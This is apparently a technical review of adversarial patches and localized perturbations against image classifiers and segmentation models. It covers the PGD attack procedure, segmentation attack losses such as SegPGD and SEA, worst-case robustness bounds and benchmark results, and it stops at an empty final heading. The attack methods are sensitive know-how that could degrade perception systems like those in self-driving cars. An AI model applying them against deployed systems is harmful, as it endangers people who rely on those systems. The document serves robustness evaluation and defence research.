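# Adversarial patches and localized perturbations: why the worst case is hard to measure in vision models

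## Localized perturbations and what worst-case robustness means

An image classification model assigns one label to a whole picture, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An object detection model lists the objects in a picture and gives each one a category and a rectangular box to mark its position. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class label, such as road, car or sky. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists pedestrian detection for self-driving cars as a typical use of object detection, and robotics and medical imaging as uses of segmentation.

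Models for all these tasks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an image that make the model's output wrong, although a person would still recognise the picture. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces such attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and on image-classifying neural networks in 2013. Most early attacks on image models changed every pixel slightly. A localized perturbation changes only the pixels in one part of the image.

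Some notation makes this exact. Let x be the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let δ be a grid of changes of the same size. The perturbation mask M is a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the attacker may change the pixel. The perturbed image is then

(x + δ)·M + x·(1 − M)

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the formula gives x + δ, and outside it gives back x. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, published in September 2025, use this formula to test segmentation models on driving scenes. They also set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value, and test budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smaller budget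 lets a value move up or down by 16 levels, about 6% of the full range.

For segmentation, we also define the fooling region F, the set of pixels whose predictions the attacker tries to make wrong. F refers to the model's output, so it need not overlap with M, which refers to the input. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) give the example of an attacker who changes only road pixels to make the model mislabel the cars. Their attacker also tries to keep every prediction outside F unchanged. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues drop that second aim. This difference matters when looking for the worst case, because an attacker who must preserve some labels has less freedom to damage the others.

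### Faint perturbations and patches

With a small ε, a localized perturbation is faint and a viewer may miss it. An adversarial patch has no such limit, so the attacker can replace the pixels inside the mask with any valid colours. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, write the result as (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where m is the mask and δ is now the patch itself rather than an amount added to the image. A patch is therefore the extreme case of the first formula, with ε as large as the whole range of pixel values.

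The literature often uses "localized" for both faint noise confined to a region and plainly visible patches. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), which confines faint noise to a mask, describes localized attacks as often less perceptible than whole-image ones, but then includes two well-known attacks that use plainly visible patches in its list of localized attacks.

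The earlier of those two comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits their paper, *Adversarial Patch*, with introducing the patch attack. They placed a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Soon afterwards, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) showed in *LaVAN* that visible noise over about 2% of an image, well away from the main object, could also change the label. The noise that they tuned to one image and one position stopped working if they moved it by a single pixel. A little earlier, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, had put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier that they had trained themselves gave the wrong label they were aiming for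 in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. All of these results concern models that are now old.

Physical attacks of this sort need large changes because, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, a camera may fail to register very small ones. An attacker with a printer would so normally choose a patch, while faint perturbations mostly suit someone who can edit the digital image. Testing a model against one kind of attack is a poor guide to how it handles the other. A model may withstand every change of up to 16/255 in a region and still fail when a sticker covers that region.

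Visibility does not separate them cleanly, however. Dutta and Zhang place no limit on the size of their changes, yet make patches that are hard to see by choosing positions where the picture has a lot of texture and preserving the base colour of each pixel. Brown and colleagues considered patches that had to stay within ε of an innocent-looking starting picture. That ε limits only the distance from the starting picture, and the patch can still differ from the scene underneath by any amount, so it is still a patch.

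### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Random changes to a small region almost never fool the model, so the attacker has to search for one that does. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. For a localized perturbation, the search runs as follows.

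1. Set δ to zero, or to random values between −ε and +ε inside the mask.
2. Run the perturbed image through the model and compute the loss. In segmentation, add up the loss over the pixels in F.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value inside M whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α·sign(gradient).
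5. Project. If a value of δ has gone beyond ±ε, bring it back to the limit, and if a pixel has left the range from 0 to 1, bring it back too.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose ε is 16/255, α is 2/255 and δ starts at zero. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after eight rounds and stays there, but it moves back if the sign flips. Step 4 uses only the sign because each pixel has its own limit. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would push every pixel to its limit in whichever direction helps the attack. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, does this in a single full-size step. A real network's loss is far from linear, so the attack here takes many small steps. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues mostly use 50 rounds, and Nakka and Salzmann allow up to 100.

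An attacker can use the same search to make a patch by dropping the ε limit from step 5 and keeping only the valid pixel range. Brown and colleagues averaged over random images, positions, sizes and rotations during the search to get a patch that works on many images.

PGD searches for a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they concluded that much higher maxima are hard to find with gradients, though isolated ones might exist. They tested tiny images with one label each and let the attack change every pixel. Their result is decent evidence for that setting, but much weaker evidence for an attack confined to a small mask in a large street scene, where the attacker tries to make many thousands of predictions wrong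 at once.

Computing the gradient in step 3 normally requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, or work from the final labels alone, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to a classifier. The attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four models and trying it on a fifth.

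Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat, but white-box attacks test the worst case better, because a damaging perturbation exists whether or not a particular attacker knows enough to find it. NIST gives testing the worst case as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

### Measuring the damage

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. It is simple, but large classes dominate it. For example, if an image has 95 road pixels and 5 pedestrian pixels, a model that labels every pixel as road has 95% pixel accuracy but misses the pedestrian completely.

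Mean intersection over union (mIoU) corrects for this by scoring each class separately and averaging the scores. A class's score is the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the true labels, divided by the number that have it in at least one. In the example, road scores 95/100 and pedestrian scores 0/5, so the mIoU is 0.475. An attack that erases small objects may halve the mIoU while barely changing the pixel accuracy.

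Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted pixels, on which the attack achieves its aim, and it depends heavily on what that aim is. Karmon and colleagues put patches made of valid colours in the corner of 100 test images. The same patches succeeded 28.3% of the time when the classifier had to give the attacker's chosen label with at least 90% confidence, 74.1% when the chosen label only had to come first, and 78.9% when any wrong label counted.

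Segmentation papers also measure attacks in different ways. Nakka and Salzmann count an untargeted attack as successful on a pixel if its label differs from the one the model gave before the attack, and they compute a version of mIoU from the same comparison. Both metrics measure how much the output changed, so an attack can "succeed" by correcting a pixel that the model originally had wrong. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues compare predictions with the true labels instead. In their adversarial tests they count only the pixels outside the mask M, since accuracy inside it usually drops to nearly zero whatever the model. Neither choice is wrong, but a success rate from one paper and an accuracy from the other cannot be used in the same ranking of models.

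### The worst case and its two bounds

All the metrics above describe what happened under some particular perturbation. Worst-case robustness is about every perturbation that the attacker could have chosen. Mądry and colleagues express it as a maximum. Let S be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, f the model and y the correct label. The worst case for the image x is

max over δ in S of Loss(f(x + δ), y)

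For a faint localized attack, S contains every δ that is zero outside the mask M and stays within ±ε inside it. For a patch, S contains every valid filling of the mask. If the attacker may also choose where to put the mask, S includes the valid fillings at every position. The worst case is defined only relative to a stated set S.

Researchers usually summarize a classifier's robustness by its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation in S. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that for the standard sets of whole-image perturbations, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by bounding it from above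 and below.

One way to estimate worst-case robustness is to attack the model. A successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better one might have worked. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls this figure "empirical robust accuracy" and stresses that it refers to a fixed set of attacks.

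On the other side is the certificate, a mathematical proof that the prediction on a given image stays correct for every perturbation in S. Here it is the failures that prove nothing, because a model may be robust on an image although the method could not show it. The share of images with a certificate is thus a lower bound, and

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those, and a certificate proves that 30 of the remaining 50 are robust. The model's robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, with 20 images undecided. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound.

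The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) made an early comparison on small networks. The bounds were fairly close for one network that was easy to attack, but far apart for another that was trained on adversarial examples and held up well against PGD. Only the network trained specifically for certification was robust and also had a narrow gap. Croce and colleagues rank models only by their accuracy under attack, arguing that certificates often understate robustness by a lot. To tighten this bound, they run four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The top model in their 2021 table kept an accuracy of 66.58%, which an evaluation with an additional attack lowered to 66.56%. The small drop is reassuring, but both figures are still upper bounds, and attacks that work in similar ways may all miss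 the same perturbation.

Whether a bound holds also depends on the set of perturbations the attacker may use. A perturbation that works with the mask at the centre of the image is still a valid attack when the mask may go anywhere, because the larger set contains the smaller one. Certificates carry over in the opposite direction, from larger sets to smaller ones. A proof that covers every patch of a given size and position also covers every faint perturbation in the same place, whereas a proof for changes of up to 16/255 gives no guarantee against patches.

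In segmentation, the prediction for an image is rarely entirely right or wrong, so the natural counterpart of robust accuracy is the lowest pixel accuracy that any one perturbation in S can cause. The pixel accuracy on an attacked image is again an upper bound on this minimum. The bound may be loose even if PGD finds the perturbation with the highest total loss, because pixel accuracy depends only on the number of errors. A few pixels misclassified with high confidence can add more to the loss than many that are barely misclassified.

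## Why one attack can understate the damage

An attack on a classifier needs to change only one label, while an attack on a segmentation model tries to change as many pixel labels as it can with a single perturbed image, and a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. One run of one attack can understate the model's vulnerability because a perturbation that makes some pixels wrong may leave others right, even if a different perturbation could change them. A weak search may also stop at a perturbation that does far less damage than the most harmful one available.

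### One perturbation for all pixels, or one for each

Some notation makes the competition between pixels precise. Let S again be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, and let the fooling region F contain N pixels. For each pixel i in F, let eᵢ(δ) be 1 if the model labels that pixel wrongly under the perturbation δ, and 0 if it labels it correctly. Then define

J = max over δ in S of (1/N) · Σ eᵢ(δ)

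P = (1/N) · Σ [max over δ in S of eᵢ(δ)]

The joint damage, J, is the largest share of pixels that any one perturbation makes wrong, so the lowest pixel accuracy an attacker can cause in F is 1 − J. The separate damage, P, is the share of pixels that can be made wrong by some perturbation, which may differ from pixel to pixel.

J is never larger than P. For any perturbation δ in S and any pixel i, eᵢ(δ) is at most the maximum of eᵢ over S. Averaging over all N pixels shows that the share of pixels wrong under δ is at most P. This holds for every δ in S, including the most damaging one, whose share is J. J and P are equal only if a single perturbation in S causes errors at all the pixels where any perturbation in S can cause one.

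P and J can differ even when the attacker controls only one pixel value. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower that value by up to ε, and the output has two pixels. Raising the value by more than ε/2 makes output pixel 1 wrong, and lowering it by more than ε/2 makes output pixel 2 wrong. Each output pixel is vulnerable, so P is 1, but no single change makes both wrong, so J is 1/2.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) examine the same inequality from the defender's side in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. A proof that treats each prediction separately implicitly assumes the attacker can use a different input against each one, which makes the model look weaker than it is. They work mainly with graphs, where attacking some nodes may require adding an edge that must be absent to attack others, and they name image segmentation as another task with this structure.

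The gap between P and J is sometimes negligible. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) changed a randomly selected street scene by at most 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the step between two neighbouring colour levels. An ordinary network then mislabelled 99.18% of the pixels, so the gap for that image is less than one percentage point. The gap starts to matter when the model is more robust or the attacker has too little freedom to cause all the possible errors at once.

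### Ten pixels and three attacks

Now suppose that a model labels all ten pixels of a tiny image correctly, and a tester runs three attacks on it.

| | Pixels made wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 to 6 | 40% |
| Attack B | 5 to 8 | 60% |
| Attack C | 9 and 10 | 80% |
| Per-image worst case | 1 to 6, from attack A | 40% |
| Per-pixel union | 1 to 10 | 0% |

A tester who ran only attack C would report an accuracy of 80%. The per-image worst case keeps the most damaging of the three results, which is the model's 40% accuracy on the perturbed image from attack A. The per-pixel union counts a pixel as wrong if any of the attacks made it wrong. This gives an accuracy of 0%, although the model scores at least 40% on each of the three images. Adding the three perturbations together wouldn't reliably produce an image with 0% accuracy, because the sum may exceed the limit ε, and even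 within the limit, the changes from B and C may undo the errors caused by A.

Even when a tester has run only a few attacks, the per-image worst case is an upper bound on the true lowest accuracy, 1 − J, but the per-pixel union can be higher or lower than the true value. If an undiscovered perturbation D makes pixels 1 to 9 wrong, the lowest accuracy is 10%. The union's 0% then exaggerates the damage that one perturbation can do. If the tester had run only A and B, the union would have been 20%, so a union of weak attacks can also understate the damage.

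Which of the two scores is more useful depends on the question. An attacker who puts one patch in front of a car's camera causes the damage of A, B or C alone. In a video, the attacker could switch between them, so that each pixel would be wrong at some point, but never all in the same frame. The union is better for finding which parts of a scene are exposed to at least one attack, which is how region-aware multi-attack analysis uses it.

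An evaluation over a whole test set can legitimately choose the most damaging attack for each image, because the attacker perturbs each image independently. Halmosi and Jelasity define their combined score this way, averaging the lowest score that any attack reached on each image. Picking the single attack with the lowest average over all images can give the model a higher score. If one attack ruins half of the images and a second ruins the other half, each alone leaves an average of about 50%, while choosing the worse attack for each image brings the average near zero.

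### How the search goes wrong

Early evaluations of segmentation models used attacks designed for classifiers, with few changes. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 evaluation of a range of networks, reported that some accepted findings about iterative attacks on classifiers did not carry over to segmentation. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *TsallisPGD* that the weak early attacks led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers.

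Running the same attack for more rounds can reveal much more damage. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) retested a model that Xu, Zhao and Jia had published a year earlier. Its training method, DDC-AT, is a form of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, the model's mIoU was 28.46% after 10 rounds of PGD at ε = 8/255, 19.03% after 20, 14.30% after 40 and 10.51% after 100. DDC-AT also did better than plain adversarial training with PGD at 10 and 20 rounds, but worse at 40 and 100.

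Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, trace much of the problem to the loss. For each pixel, the model computes a score for each of K classes and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Let p be the probability of the correct class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, and a standard attack tries to raise its sum over all pixels. Each output pixel contributes to the gradient of this sum, and the size of its contribution depends partly on how sensitive the loss is to that pixel's scores.

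For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's score is that class's probability, and with respect to the correct class's score it is p − 1. The squared length of the gradient is therefore (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong classes. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives (1 − p)²/(K − 1). It is also at most 1 − p, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. So

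K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ squared length ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both limits rise as p falls towards 0, so the more confidently wrong a pixel is, the more it influences the attacker's next step. This does no harm against a classifier, where the attack is finished once the single label is wrong. In segmentation, the attacker gains nothing by pushing a wrong pixel further, yet thousands of such pixels may outweigh the ones that the model still labels correctly. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so each pixel value in the image moves in the direction with the larger total contribution.

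The bounds alone don't show that already misclassified pixels have the most influence, because an output pixel's influence also depends on how its scores change with the image. But Gu and colleagues tracked the loss during their attacks and found that these pixels did dominate the total.

### Losses that concentrate on the remaining pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, splits the loss in two and weights the parts differently:

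(1 − λ) · (loss of the correct pixels) + λ · (loss of the wrong pixels)

In round t of T, λ is (t − 1)/(2T). It starts at 0, so only the correct pixels count at first, and the wrong ones then gain weight until both groups count almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works badly because ignored pixels can become correct again a few rounds later. CosPGD, a slightly later attack by Agnihotri and Keuper, doesn't use a schedule. As Matyasko and colleagues describe it, each pixel's weight is proportional to the cosine similarity between the model's original and current outputs, so a pixel loses weight as its output moves away from the original.

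Croce and colleagues try two other corrections. Masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel from the loss, which removes the pull entirely but brings back the risk of pixels flipping back and forth. A balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that the attack on mIoU has a target it can compute one image at a time. A class's intersection over union is at most the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, so mIoU is at most the average of these shares. Lowering that average therefore lowers the upper limit on mIoU.

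The other correction replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from putting everything on the correct class. It never exceeds log 2. The derivative with respect to the correct class's score has size

½ · p · (1 − p) · log((1 + p)/p)

and this goes to zero as p does, so confidently wrong pixels fade out without a mask. Putting numbers into the formulas shows how differently the losses treat the same pixel:

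| Probability of the correct class | Model's label | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | wrong | 0.95 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 0.001 | wrong | 0.999 | 0 | 0.003 |

Under cross-entropy, a misclassified pixel whose true class has probability p = 0.05 gets 19 times the gradient of a correctly classified pixel at p = 0.95. Jensen-Shannon reduces this ratio to about four and gives the most weight to undecided pixels, with a peak near p = 0.3. The loss therefore only partly corrects the imbalance, and an attack that uses it may still make slow progress on pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

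Croce and colleagues suspect that the better choice depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε is large, the attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely flip back, so it can safely mask them out. When ε is small, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and the attack has to keep accounting for all of them.

They also start the search with a larger budget than the test's limit, ε, because in early experiments the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Of 300 rounds, the first 90 use 2ε, the next 90 use 1.5ε and the last 120 use ε. Each time the budget shrinks, they project the perturbation back to the smaller limit. For the same number of rounds, this usually did more damage than one long run at ε or three restarts of 100 rounds.

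The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs the masked, balanced and Jensen-Shannon attacks separately on every image and keeps the worst result. The table gives the pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC of an adversarially trained model that labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images.

| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0% | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 74.2% | 45.3% |
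| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 74.0% | 31.5% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4% | 77.4% | 36.9% |
| SEA | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |

At 12/255, the model keeps 45.3% accuracy under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA, a difference of 17.2 points. The masked attack alone accounts for 13.8 points, and choosing the worst result for each image adds 3.4. At 8/255, the best single attack is only 0.3 points stronger than SegPGD, but choosing the worst of three results for each image lowers accuracy by another 2.2 points. The attacks do similar damage on average at this size, but to different images. At 4/255, neither the best single attack nor choosing among the three makes much difference.

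Better searching explains most of the gap at 12/255, but the table doesn't show how much of that comes from the loss and how much from the rest of the search, because the attacks differed in more than their losses. Croce and colleagues had to write their own versions of SegPGD and CosPGD, and ran them with ordinary PGD steps, while the new losses had an adaptive step size and the shrinking budget. SEA also uses 900 rounds in total, compared with 300.

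The worst case over several attacks is harder to compute for mIoU. The usual mIoU pools pixels from the entire test set before dividing, so switching the attack on one image changes the numerator and denominator for several classes. Croce and colleagues start with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall, then go through the images in random order and switch attacks wherever this lowers the total, until no switch helps. This may not find the lowest possible mIoU. At 12/255 it gives an mIoU of 5.5%, compared with 15.8% for SegPGD.

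### Ten attacks on 22 models

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, applied a larger set of attacks to most of the robust segmentation models then known. They ran ten attacks with ε = 8/255 on 22 adversarially trained models and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four of the attacks came from an earlier version of SEA. Others searched for the smallest perturbation that makes nearly all pixels wrong, which they then reduced to the permitted size.

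The results for one network design, PSPNet, on PASCAL VOC are typical. "Half" and "all" refer to the share of attacked images in each training batch.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT, half | 91.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, half | 91.23% | 0.51% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD, half | 88.19% | 0.19% | 0.00% |
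| PGD, all | 79.26% | 39.25% | 8.15% |
| SegPGD, all | 79.12% | 46.15% | 9.06% |

Every model trained on half clean and half attacked images scored close to zero, including those their developers had reported as robust. One of these, the DDC-AT model, had earlier kept an mIoU of 28.46% after 10 rounds of PGD and 10.51% after 100. Stronger attacks don't explain the whole drop, because the evaluations also differed. The earlier studies attacked overlapping tiles of each image and averaged the predictions where tiles met, which raises scores. But Croce and colleagues also reduced a DDC-AT model to 0.0% at 8/255 using a third procedure, so the conclusion that it has no robustness at this budget looks secure.

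The models trained only on attacked images kept some accuracy under attack, but most of it came from correctly labelled background pixels. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC test images, and without it the accuracy under attack was below 10%. Even on clean images, these models labelled only about 40% of object pixels correctly.

The scores from individual attacks show most clearly how much one attack can miss. For a DDC-AT model on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the mIoU averaged over images was 49.63% without an attack. One of the ten attacks reduced it to 45.29%, and another reduced it to 0.64%. A tester who ran only the first would have concluded that the model was almost immune to attack.

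Halmosi and colleagues stress that no attack was best everywhere and that combining attacks is often much stronger than using any one alone. For models with some real robustness, however, the extra damage was modest. On Cityscapes, the most damaging single attack left one such model with 50.45% pixel accuracy, and choosing the most damaging attack for each image lowered this to 48.38%. Having at least one good attack mattered much more than combining several good ones. But a tester cannot know in advance which attack will work well on a new model.

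### Small objects disappear first

The same study found that the usual way of computing mIoU, which pools pixels across all images, hides damage to small objects. Suppose a test set has two photographs of birds. In the first, the model finds all 900 pixels of a large bird, and in the second, an attack makes it miss all 100 pixels of a small one. Pooling the pixels gives an intersection over union of 900/1,000, or 0.9, even though the model missed one of the two birds entirely. Computing the score for each photograph and averaging gives (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

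Halmosi and colleagues computed mIoU both pooled and averaged over images for the adversarially trained models of Croce and colleagues, the most robust in their set. For the smaller of two such models, the attack reduced pooled mIoU from 72.09% to 32.79% and the per-image average from 74.07% to 13.20%. They suggest that training made the model more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted masks fit this explanation, since small birds disappear while a large one stays mostly intact. For a driving system, small objects include distant pedestrians. An evaluation that runs strong attacks may still understate the damage if it reports only pixel accuracy or pooled mIoU.

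### Evaluations since 2025

Newer studies have applied these lessons unevenly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, far more than earlier studies, and takes a model's lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD as its worst case. It runs each attack for 20 rounds, on the grounds that 20 are enough to compare models. The exact number hardly matters for ordinary models, since almost all of them failed completely at 8/255, but the argument is doubtful for adversarially trained ones. In tests by Gu and colleagues, DDC-AT and plain PGD training swapped ranks between 20 and 40 rounds.

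*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, a January 2026 paper by Song, Zhou and colleagues, reports a training method that beats several earlier ones. The main comparison uses 10 and 20 rounds of PGD and an older classification attack, but not SEA. One of the best models, trained on PASCAL VOC, keeps an mIoU of 39.88% after 10 rounds and 26.59% after 20. The score drops by a third when the attack runs twice as long, so it has clearly not settled, and the 20-round figure is a poor guide to where it would settle.

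Matyasko and colleagues make the fairest comparison of losses so far. All their attacks use the same 300 rounds, adaptive steps and shrinking budget, so only the loss differs. Their own loss has a parameter q that decides which pixels get the most weight. By their estimate, the gradient peaks where the correct class has probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). The peak is at 0.5 when q = 0 and at 0.8 when q = −3. As q approaches 1, the peak moves to 0 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. No fixed value of q was best across datasets, models and budgets. They therefore start with a negative q, to work on the pixels the model gets right with the most confidence, and raise it towards 1 during the attack. This schedule had the best average rank among the attacks they compared, including the masked and Jensen-Shannon attacks.

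The erosion attack works in the opposite order, starting with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and then spreading to more confident ones. Its designers also report better results than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. The two findings may be compatible, because the erosion attack's confidence limit passes 0.98 by the third of up to 50 rounds, so it soon attacks nearly every correctly classified pixel. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say which order is better or whether the order matters much over a long run.

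Newer segmentation models are no safer when they lack special training. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) attacks models that mark whatever object a user specifies with a word, a point or a box. The attacker computes a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that works on many images. This is harder than attacking a single image, yet on one dataset the perturbation cut the image mIoU from 78.42% to 3.96%.

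### What carries over to localized attacks

The evidence above comes from perturbations of the whole image, except for the ten-pixel example, which holds for any attack. The inequality between J and P also holds for localized perturbations, because its proof makes no assumption about what S contains. The gradient analysis also applies, because a mask M removes the gradient at image pixels outside the mask but does not change the weight that the loss gives to each output pixel. When an attacker uses cross-entropy to search within a small mask, the loss still gives the most weight to the confidently wrong pixels in F.

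Competition between output pixels could well be stronger under a localized attack than under a whole-image one. If two output pixels depend mostly on different parts of the image, a whole-image attacker can adjust each part separately, since every pixel value has its own limit ε. A localized attacker has to affect both through the same small mask, and the best change for one may be the worst for the other. But a small mask also reduces the number of pixels that any perturbation can make wrong, which lowers P. The gap between J and P may therefore grow or shrink, and we can't determine which from whole-image results.

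Accuracy figures from whole-image attacks do not carry over to localized ones. For the same ε, every localized perturbation is also a whole-image perturbation, so the worst localized attack can do at most as much damage as the worst whole-image attack. A model that scores zero when the attacker may change every pixel may keep most of its accuracy when the attacker controls only one corner, or it may lose much of it. Nakka and Salzmann showed such losses for some networks with perturbations covering as little as 2.3% of the image. Adversarial patches have no limit ε, so these tests do not cover them, and a patch attack can't start with a larger ε and shrink it.

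*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, August 2026) gives some direct evidence that restricted perturbations suffer from the same problems. Its attack changes only a few per cent of the pixels, sets the red, green and blue values of each to either 0 or 255, and uses only the model's final labels. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method, adapted from other tasks, kept returning to large or easily fooled regions and neglected the other classes. It also rewarded any change of label from one step to the next, even when a pixel went from a wrong label back to its original one. The new attack searches class by class and rewards only a net increase in changed labels. On Cityscapes, with about 1,000 queries per image, the earlier method reduced a PSPNet's mIoU from 0.793 to 0.153 by changing 4.61% of the pixels, while the new one reduced it to 0.057 by changing 3.53%. The changed pixels may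 lie anywhere in the image, so the attack is not localized, but the result shows that a good search is still needed even when only a few pixels can change.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues mostly use 50 rounds in their localized tests, which may also be too few. In the whole-image tests by Gu and colleagues, the scores of several adversarially trained models were still falling between 40 and 100 rounds. A smaller mask gives the search fewer values to adjust, but the objective still adds up the losses of thousands of output pixels, so there is no good reason to assume the search converges sooner. Testers can check by running the attack for longer and with a different loss. If the accuracy drops noticeably, the original figure was too high, but a stable figure may only mean that both attacks fell short of the worst case.

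## How a small perturbed region changes predictions elsewhere

A perturbation can change a prediction only if the network carries information from the perturbed pixels to that prediction. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each layer computes every value from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3. The part of the input image that can affect an output pixel is called its receptive field, and a perturbation outside it has no effect on that output pixel. With 3 by 3 windows, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 11 after five. Most networks also reduce the resolution between layers, which widens the receptive field much faster. If each of the five layers halves the resolution, the receptive field is 63 pixels wide. Pixels near its centre usually have more influence than those near its edge, because more paths through the network connect them to the output.

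A grey surface may be road or wall depending on what surrounds it, so designers of segmentation networks have looked for ways to use more of the scene. Dilated convolutions space out the positions each filter reads so that it covers a larger area. PSPNet averages its internal features over regions of several sizes, up to the whole image, and passes the averages to every position. If an attack changes the features at one of n positions by Δ, the whole-image average changes by Δ/n, and this change reaches every output pixel. The attacker can offset the division by n with a large Δ or by controlling several positions.

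Self-attention connects distant parts of an image more directly. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into tiles, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a vector called a token. From every token it computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. With d as the length of a key,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The product of query i and key j, divided by √d, is a score Zᵢⱼ. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

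αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ)

Token i then becomes the weighted sum of all the values, so a single layer can carry information from any tile to any other.

Pooling gives each position a fixed weight of 1/n, but attention weights depend on the image, so an attacker can change them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tiles. If all the scores for one query are equal, each tile has a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one tile's score by 8, its weight rises to e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or about 94%, and the result for that query comes almost entirely from that tile. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on a patch defence, calls this an "attention hijack".

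### Changing the background to relabel the cars

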